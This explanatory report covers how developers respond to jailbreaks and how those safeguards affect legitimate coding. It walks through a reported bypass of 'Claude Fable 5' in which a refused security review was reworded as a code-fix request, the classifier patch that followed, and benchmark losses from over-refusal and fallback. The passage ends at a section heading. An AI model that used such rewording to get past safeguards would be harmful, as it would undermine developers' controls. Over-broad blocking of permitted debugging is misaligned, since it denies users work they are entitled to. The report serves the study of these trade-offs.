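# How defences against jailbreaks affect coding and other legitimate technical uses of language models

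## What do developers change when a model is jailbroken?

Developers of large language models forbid some uses, such as making malicious software or designing dangerous biological viruses. They enforce these bans with safeguards, which include training, filters, monitoring and access controls. Users keep finding ways around the safeguards, and when developers tighten them in response, they also block some harmless work. This often affects programmers, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it start from the same knowledge. Security researchers and biologists have similar trouble. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, both acknowledge this problem.

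### Terms

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords and the model declines, which is called a refusal. If the user then disguises the request until the model writes the program, the disguised request is a jailbreak.

Safeguards also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that they treat as harmful. For example, a filter against hacking might block a student's question about why a program crashes on long input. Over-refusal is the tendency to decline harmless requests, whichever safeguard causes it. A coding assistant that regularly declines to debug login pages over-refuses.

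Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, where the same help serves both protective and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to patch the program or break into a system that runs it. A filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Where a developer can respond

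A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Of the six usual places to respond to a jailbreak, only safety training changes the weights. The other five act on what surrounds the model. Users interact with the whole deployed system, which includes the model, its filters and any weaker model used as a backup.

The fastest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. New wording takes effect as soon as the developer publishes it, without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI used instructions this way for a different problem in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI added instructions to the model's command-line tool so that the model would ask before proceeding when its edits conflicted with the user's. Instructions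 alone are a weak defence against jailbreaks, though, because the model receives them as text and a user can supply text that counteracts them.

Further safety training changes the weights so that the model itself declines certain requests. This is slow because the developer has to assemble examples, train on them and check that nothing else has got worse, so the change often arrives with a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an indication of the possible gain. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate the gain, because in similar tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Training can also teach a model to answer in part instead of refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex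 to "safe-complete" high-risk dual-use requests by answering as helpfully as it can without the risky detail, though a programmer might think such an answer is merely vague.

Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests or outputs and can block them. They are well suited to patches because a developer can retrain one without changing the main model. In June 2026 the US government learned of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest general model, and restricted access to the model. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

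OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex has two stages. A fast classifier picks out material about cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower model then classifies that material as harmful, high-risk dual use or acceptable. OpenAI tested the second stage on past jailbreaks and borderline cases. It flagged 77.8% of the user prompts that were harmful or high-risk dual use, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in those two categories. OpenAI chose that balance to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the figures do not give the error rate on everyday traffic.

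Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Developers can change this routing rule without any training. At launch, Fable 5 sent every kind of flagged request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that with its classifiers and fallback in place, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

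Account restrictions apply across a user's requests. They can start during a session and end later, again with no change to the weights. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access to the company's most cyber-capable models, with a seven-day period, once suspicious activity passes a threshold. A business that doesn't give each end user a separate identifier can lose access for everyone. For Astra, OpenAI combines account restrictions with training. It trained the model to be able to apply a stricter refusal boundary, and uses that boundary for accounts flagged as potentially high risk.

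Trusted access instead loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The delay is mostly the time taken to process applications. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the basic tier and within two weeks for teams that do authorised attack testing. Developers can loosen safeguards without changing the model's weights. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it also gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

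If two systems share their weights and differ only in a classifier, a gap in their coding results suggests that the classifier affects coding. Tests of the model alone cannot show this effect. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but it ran those tests without the system-level safeguards, so the results do not show how those safeguards affect paying users.

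### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a program crashes whenever someone enters a long name, because it writes past the end of the memory reserved for the name and overwrites whatever is next to it. Attackers look for such memory errors because they can sometimes use carefully chosen input to take control of the program. The programmer only wants to stop the crash, and gives the file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Fable 5 selected.

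Developers first change the classifiers, which Anthropic says check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web results. A comment about an old exploit, left years ago in a source file, might trigger a block even if the programmer typed only "fix the crash". If that happens, a notice appears, Opus 4.8 runs the same request, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. If the programmer has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

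Software that calls Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface gets a terser refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a response that looks successful but has no content, with a stop reason of "refusal" and, in this case, the category "cyber". The request ends there unless the developer has set up a fallback.

If the request gets past the classifiers, the model may still decline it because of its training. Anthropic distinguishes this from a classifier block, although the interface returns the same stop reason for both.

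A classifier can also block the answer while the model is writing it. Fable 5 might explain the error, correct it, and then start writing a test input that reproduces the crash, to confirm that the repair works. Because that input resembles the first step of an attack, a classifier can then cut the answer off. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial output unless a fallback model takes over. The fallback model has its own safeguards, so the second attempt can fail too. If it does, the programmer can reword the request or, for defensive security work, apply for verification.

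A flagged message can affect the rest of the conversation. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and Anthropic warns that the original request, still in the history, may trigger the same safeguard again. In the API, if fallback is set up, later turns usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. If a safeguard misreads one file, a programmer can end up using the weaker model for most of a debugging session.

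On OpenAI's systems, the same programmer might first notice a delay. In mid-2026 its coding tool, Codex, displayed a message about additional safety checks, followed by either the answer or the words "This content can't be shown". After a run of flagged requests, OpenAI could apply the checks to every request from the account. OpenAI added another monitor with Astra, which watches for unauthorised actions by the model itself and can pause or stop a task. This monitor has nothing to do with jailbreaks, but a programmer whose long job halts may not know that. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work with no obvious link to security.

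### Three causes of a blocked request

Only some of these blocks come from a patch for a known jailbreak, though they all look much alike to users. Someone reports a technique, the developer trains a safeguard to stop it, and the safeguard also blocks harmless requests that resemble the technique. The remedy is a more precise patch. The new Fable 5 classifier is an example of such a safeguard. Anthropic said at its release that it would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

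Other requests are blocked because a standing policy puts the topic off limits, and would be blocked even if nobody had ever jailbroken the model. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two groups of requests blocked by default. "Prohibited use" covered work with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. "High risk dual use" covered work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, and defenders could apply to have it unblocked. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version of Astra similarly refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, the small demonstrations that prove a flaw is real. A security researcher stopped by such a rule may be doing harmless work, but the safeguard is working as its developer intended. The researcher would therefore need a different policy or an exemption, not a more accurate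 classifier.

Safeguards can also misread requests that the policy allows and block them by mistake. In a support thread for the code editor Cursor, *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, one reply describes a user whose game code contained words like "explode" or "destroy" and was flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. The reply is anecdotal and its explanation of the trigger looks like a guess, but nobody has a policy against explosions in a game.

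The memory error could fall under any of the three. Looking for the bug might resemble a technique that a recent patch targets. The policy might also cover it, depending on what the programmer supplies. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* permits scanning source code for vulnerabilities but lists scanning compiled programs among the requests that may fall back to another model. Or the classifier may have made a mistake. The three are even harder to tell apart because developers also keep a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

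Most published data do not separate these causes. The category in an Anthropic refusal identifies the subject, such as "cyber" or "bio", but not whether a patch, a policy or a mistake caused the refusal. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines real attempts at misuse, biology questions that the company had chosen to redirect, and debugging requests that a classifier flagged by mistake, so it cannot show how much harmless work a jailbreak patch stopped. The following sections therefore state which cause each piece of evidence concerns, or note that its publisher did not distinguish them.

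## What happened when a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was patched?

Users usually experience the effects of patches, standing policies and classifier mistakes together. These effects are easier to separate in the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic changed one classifier in response to one report and said publicly that the change would hinder ordinary programming. Anthropic was under unusual pressure to make the change, because the US government had imposed controls that took the model offline three days after its release, and officials wanted a fix before they would allow it back online.

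### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that it already considered stricter than ideal. It said at launch that it had tuned them cautiously to release the model quickly, and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. The safety margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of forbidden work, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

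On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is still unclear why Amazon was testing the model. In *The Once and Future Fable 3 Fix This Code* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz cites an anonymous source who said that the White House had asked Amazon to test the model, and a Financial Times report that Amazon's chief executive had discussed only broader concerns about AI. He notes that the two accounts conflict. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

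The two sides also give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

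The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence. The essay adds that the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

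### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the report, has given the fullest public description of it. She runs the firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris explained in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

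Those scripts are the most contentious part of the report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the suspension, mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris had by then said something similar in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). She said that the test scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code, though the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. The researchers had therefore obtained at least one output that Fable 5's safeguards should have stopped.

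Anthropic checked whether weaker models could match the reported results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all identified the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models, which also affects how much protection the later block could add.

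Mowshowitz thinks the government's case was very weak, but he sets out the best argument for it. The flaws in the demonstration may have been trivial, but the request still got past Fable 5's restrictions, and it might also work on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic's comparison used the cases in the report, so it cannot rule this out. Mowshowitz suggests testing this directly on real, unrepaired software in which Mythos has exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would try the technique on Fable 5, and their results would be compared with those of people using the weaker models.

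### Why a narrow patch was hard

The program from the previous section that crashes when someone enters a long name shows the difficulty. To repair it, the model has to find the faulty line, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the fault was. The test that confirms the repair contains input that triggers the fault. An attacker with a copy of the program would find the repair and the test useful, and could ask for them in the same words as a developer would. The attacker would still have to build a working attack, but would know where to start.

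Many jailbreaks disguise a request, and a classifier can learn to recognise the disguise. This one gave a classifier little to recognise, because a request to fix some code is among the most common requests programmers make. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which signals the new classifier uses, but they have to come largely from the code, the answer or the course of the conversation. In all of these, a programmer repairing a faulty login page can look much like the Amazon researchers.

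Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the prompts that triggered it were defensive requests. Defenders need a model that repairs a bug, explains why the repair matters and writes a test to confirm it. She wrote that if Anthropic removed that ability, the model would get worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

Leaving the safeguards unchanged would also have been awkward, because Fable 5 refused to look for security problems when asked directly but would find and repair them when asked for a fix. The refusal gave little protection if users could avoid it by rewording the request. Anthropic could have made the treatment consistent by allowing more security reviews or by blocking more repairs. Critics wanted the model to help with this work, but with the model offline and the government waiting for a fix, Anthropic chose to block more repairs.

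### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, although he cited laws that control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Most explanations came from unnamed officials in the following days. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the workaround had opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the danger was much greater than Moussouris or Anthropic suggested when describing the report. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level that Mythos had set.

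Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic denied this account to Fox Business, saying the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

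In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a reason for the government's decision on the record in testimony to a House committee. He said that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

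None of these statements gives an example of something the technique enabled on Fable 5 that a weaker model could not do. The government may have had such evidence and kept it secret, which would be normal for a security matter, but outsiders cannot assess it. Sacks's condition probably affected programmers more than the dispute over the evidence did. If Anthropic had to stop the technique to get its model back, it had good reason to accept many extra false positives to stop it reliably.

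### The new classifier

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology ends up with the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity to it, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

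Claude Fable 5 came back with a classifier that Anthropic had trained, working closely with the government, to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops this technique more than 99% of the time. On the rare occasions when an attempt gets through, Fable 5 might still reveal something, but too little to help an attacker.

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it covers the safeguards both before and after the change, so it doesn't show how much the patch strengthened them.

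The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a different jailbreak. Anthropic did not say how many extra false positives the patch caused in routine coding and debugging, though it said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce them. A software team therefore could not tell whether to expect one extra fallback a month or several a day. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions predates the patch, so it does not show the increase. The next section examines benchmark results from before and after the patch, which provide some of the missing information.

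News outlets reported the patch's drawbacks for legitimate users from the start. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) presented them as something Anthropic had admitted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Anthropic had acknowledged complaints that its safeguards were too broad on 12 June, when it cited them as evidence that the safeguards were strong.

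### The critics' case

On Sunday 14 June, security executives and researchers published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The signatories include people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom, according to Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026). The Associated Press put the number of signatories at more than 100 in *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), a story carried by Broadband Breakfast.

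The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* accepts that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but denies that they are uniquely good at it. It says many of its signatories use other models for security audits every day. Its main technical argument is that any model meant to write secure code must be able to judge whether code is insecure, so officials should not count this ability as offensive. The letter asks the government to lift the controls and to base any future rules on scientific evaluations and public rule-making, with time for companies to fix problems.

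Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report. They relied on other people's descriptions of it, although Anthropic's later tests supported their claim that other models could reproduce the results. The signatories were protesting the suspension. They noted without objection that Anthropic was already addressing the research, so their signatures are not evidence that a hundred security experts opposed the new classifier.

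Moussouris did oppose it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published after the model's return, she wrote that the patch had done what she had warned it would. Defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, some of which Fable 5 now passed to a weaker model. Most of the organisations affected would never qualify for Mythos 5. She compared the episode with export controls on "intrusion software" that a group of countries adopted in 2013 under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who share information about vulnerabilities to fix them, and she spent years helping to renegotiate that wording. She would keep some safeguards and remove those most likely to stop defenders.

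Anthropic's announcement supports Moussouris's prediction that a fix would hinder defenders, but she gives no count of interrupted tasks to show how much. Her example of an oversensitive filter, a question about flatulence in bees, concerns biology rather than the new cyber classifier. She also claimed that the behaviour could not be fixed. She seems to have meant that nobody could fix it without harming defensive work, and the patch supports that claim. If she meant that no classifier could catch the technique, she looks wrong.

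### Four categories of cyber use

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list, in four categories, of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block, and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
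| High-risk dual use | Authorised attack testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
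| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow |

The requests in the Amazon report fall into three of these categories. Repairing an already identified flaw is benign. Finding one that GPT-5.5 could also find is low-risk dual use, and writing code to exploit it is high-risk. A programmer working on a single bug can make all three kinds of request within a few minutes.

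Some boundaries also depend on facts that a classifier cannot easily detect. Whether a search for vulnerabilities counts as high or low risk depends on what other models could find in the same code, and the user is unlikely to know this either. Debugging is generally allowed, but Anthropic prohibits helping someone debug malware.

Anthropic's policy still clearly permits ordinary debugging and secure coding. The company states that its classifiers are not intended to block benign uses, and that any such blocks are "likely to be false positives as part of the safety margin". When a routine debugging request is passed from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, either the classifier has misclassified it or Anthropic has set the threshold low enough that it expected some harmless requests to be caught.

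## How much coding performance did users lose?

Anthropic gave no figure for how much harmless work its July patch would interrupt, but a few testers ran Fable 5 in June and again after it came back. They found most of the loss in debugging. On the APEX-SWE benchmark, Fable 5 lost 19 points on debugging tasks and 2 on tasks that involve building something. Its debugging score on the BridgeBench benchmark fell 60 points, but the testers gave no credit for tasks that the fallback model answered.

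Comparing Fable 5's scores in June and July shows the effect of the patch, provided the tester changed nothing else. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards, shows the combined effect of all the safeguards, including the standing bans on some security and biology work. Most outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, so although their June scores also reflect all the safeguards, they had no Mythos 5 score to compare them with.

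### How fallback changes a score

When a weaker model takes over some tasks, the benchmark score mixes the results of two models. Let f be the share of tasks that the classifiers divert, a the main model's score on the tasks it keeps, and b the score on the diverted tasks. The overall score is

S = (1 − f)a + fb

Suppose the main model scores 80% on the tasks it keeps, and the classifiers divert a quarter of all tasks to a weaker model, which solves 60% of them. The system then scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%. If the tester instead counts every diverted task as a failure, the score is 0.75 × 80 = 60%. The loss from 80% therefore appears to be either 5 points or 20, depending on how the tester scores the diverted tasks.

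Testers get a b of zero if they ignore Opus 4.8's answers in order to measure Fable 5 itself, or if they call Fable 5 through Anthropic's API without setting up a fallback. In the second case, they have no answer to grade when Fable 5 refuses. This probably explains why Opus 4.8 took over none of the 1,945 requests that Fable 5 refused in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). On RareBench, a test of medical diagnosis, only six of Fable 5's answers got through. Its first diagnosis was right in 0.36% of cases, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. With so few answers, the score isn't evidence that Fable 5 is bad at diagnosis.

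*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested the formula directly by giving the same reasoning problems to Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 alone, and Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Fable 5's classifier refused about 16% of the prompts. Opus 4.8 refused almost none, but got only 74% right. Combining Fable 5's answers with Opus 4.8's answers to the refused prompts gave a predicted score of 91%. Fable 5 with the fallback actually scored 92%, a difference of about one task in 120.

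That prediction worked because it used Opus 4.8's answers to the prompts that Fable 5 had refused. Testers rarely have those answers, so they usually have to estimate b from the weaker model's average on the whole benchmark. Classifiers don't block tasks at random, so the estimate can be far from the true value.

The value of f also depends on what a tester counts. In a long task, a single flagged step can make the whole task count as diverted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an extreme case from ProgramBench, a test that involves rebuilding a program from its compiled version. When Anthropic ran teams of Fable 5.1 agents on the test, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but under 1% of all turns. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents, addresses this by recording which model served each request and reporting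 both the share of trials with any fallback and the share of requests that fell back in each trial.

### Fable 5 before and after the patch

The most detailed before-and-after comparison is *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* by Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work. Mercor's APEX-SWE benchmark has two parts. Integration tasks involve connecting software systems, and observability tasks involve debugging a system from the logs and measurements it produces as it runs. A separate benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers professional services.

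| Test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, equal-weight mean | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The July mean matches Mercor's published overall score. Observability accounts for nine-tenths of the drop. Fable 5 still ranked first, but the patch cut its lead over Opus 4.8 roughly in half, from about 20 points in June to 9.5 in July.

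Mercor's comparison gives no fallback rate, but the formula allows an estimate. If diverted tasks counted as failures, the classifier would need to have stopped an extra 28% of observability tasks to cause the 19-point drop. If Opus 4.8 finished them, the share must be much larger, because Opus 4.8 can solve many of these tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reported that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on observability in June. If switching models lowered the score on diverted tasks by the same 26 points on average, the patch diverted about 74% of observability tasks. Mercor says blocked prompts went to Opus 4.8, which favours the higher estimate. Both estimates are rough, since the diverted tasks may not have been typical.

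The same calculation for integration gives about 3% if diverted tasks counted as failures and about 14% if Opus 4.8 finished them. The drop in integration is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

Mercor concludes from APEX-Agents that the new classifier doesn't affect professional-services work. That may be true, but the score would have barely changed however often the classifier sent tasks to Opus 4.8, because that model does almost as well as Fable 5 on the benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 42.5% in June, while Fable 5 scored 45.0% in Mercor's first announcement and 43.6% in the July comparison. Sending every task to Opus 4.8 would therefore have lowered the score by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

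### Had the model itself become worse?

In July, many users thought Fable 5 had got worse. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that "the community swore it was dumber". Fable 5's debugging score also fell from 86.2 to 25.9 when BridgeBench was rerun, but the classifier appeared to be responsible for the drop. Nine of the twelve debugging tasks had fallen back to Opus 4.8, and BridgeBench had scored all nine as zero.

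The 25.9 cannot be a plain average of the twelve tasks, because nine zeros and three perfect scores of 100 would average 25. BridgeBench must have given some tasks more weight than others or awarded points for something besides solving them, so 25.9 is not the percentage of bugs that Fable 5 fixed. The score would be 25.9 if, for example, the three remaining tasks carried 30% of the total weight and Fable 5 did as well on them as it had in June (0.3 × 86.2 ≈ 25.9), but other rules would also fit.

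BridgeBench's result also differs from what a user with automatic fallback would have experienced, because Opus 4.8 would have answered nine of the twelve tasks. If, for illustration, those nine answers had earned 70 points each and Fable 5 had kept to its June standard on the other three, the equal-weight average would have been about 74. The result is good evidence that Fable 5 had become hard to reach for debugging, at least on these twelve tasks, but it provides little evidence of how much worse the finished debugging was.

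Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, recorded little change. Its visitors ask about whatever they like, so most of their prompts probably didn't come close to triggering the new classifier, which kept f small. When a prompt did fall back to Opus 4.8, voters could still have liked its answer, so b would have been well above zero. On BridgeBench, f was large and b was zero, so the two results can both be accurate for the same system.

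The integration tasks on APEX-SWE are the best evidence that the model had not deteriorated. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 on them by roughly 14 points in June, so a general decline could have shown up there, but its score fell by only 2 points. In paddo's summary, Anthropic had left the weights alone and "caged" the model. Users who complained were still right about their own experience if they mostly did debugging, because the deployed system had become worse at debugging.

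### The same weights with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published side-by-side scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The models in each pair share weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, so its Fable scores reflect the launch safeguards, not the patch.

| Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points | Safeguards on Fable |
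|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (version 5) | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 | June launch |
| SWE-bench Pro (version 5) | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 | June launch |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (version 5) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 | June launch |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 | Earlier than those released with 5.1 |

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects by editing the code. The launch safeguards barely lowered scores on it. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, about 11 points below Mythos 5, so frequent fallback to Opus 4.8 would have noticeably lowered the score. This means the safeguards let through most ordinary repairs in a code repository before the patch.

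In Terminal-Bench, the model works through a command line. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on version 2.1, the safeguards intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If Anthropic had counted those trials as failures, Fable 5 would have scored about 70%, assuming that it matched Mythos 5's score of 88.0% on the others. On the same assumption, if Opus 4.8 had matched its own overall score of 82.7% on the diverted trials, the combined score would have been 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%. The published score is 84.3%, which implies that only about 70% of the diverted trials succeeded.

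That shortfall has a few possible causes. Opus 4.8 took over partway through, and may have done worse because it had to continue another model's half-finished work. The classifiers may also have picked out harder tasks than average. Chance could account for some of the shortfall too, since Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks only five times for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

The June comparison omits ProgramBench because Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5. Anthropic explained that the cyber classifiers block the benchmark's central task, which is reconstructing a compiled program. The score differences in the table therefore exclude a type of programming that users could barely do with Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%, so a user who fell back to Opus 4.8 would have lost around 5 points.

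Anthropic ran 660 trials of Terminal-Bench 4.0 with Mythos 5.1 and 990 with Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error, the usual size of a chance fluctuation, of 1.6 to 2 points. The gap of 5.1 points between the scores is about twice the standard error of the difference. A real loss in performance is therefore likely, but the trials are consistent with a loss of anything from almost zero to about 10 points.

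In a footnote on its launch page for Fable 5.1, which paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes this 5.1-point gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The test therefore did not use the improved safeguards that shipped with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says interrupt Claude Code sessions about 60% less often. The gap probably overstates what Fable 5.1's users lose. It is a better guide to losses before that release, although it is unclear from the footnote whether the test used exactly the safeguards that were on Fable 5 after the July patch.

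paddo argues that the whole loss fell on work the safeguards were never meant to touch, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 has "no cyber in it". The published description supports a weaker claim. It lists computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and GPU performance as the benchmark's emphasis, which leaves room for a few security tasks among the 66. Anthropic has not listed the tasks that its classifiers stopped. Still, with that mix of subjects, many of the interventions were probably false positives.

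The benchmark's maintainers also made the gap smaller than it might have been. They removed eight tasks from Terminal-Bench in version 4.0, two of them because models refused them. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceeded the output limit. Removing tasks that models refuse makes their abilities easier to compare, but it also hides some of the problems users of the deployed system would encounter.

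Elsewhere in the September system card, Anthropic handles diverted tasks differently from one benchmark to the next. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On AutomationBench, only Fable 5 did. Fable 5.1's higher score on AutomationBench, 31.4% against 17.1% for Fable 5, therefore reflects both a better model and a more lenient scoring rule. In the card's other tests, Anthropic let Opus 4.8 complete flagged cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 complete flagged biology tasks.

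### What outside testers found in June

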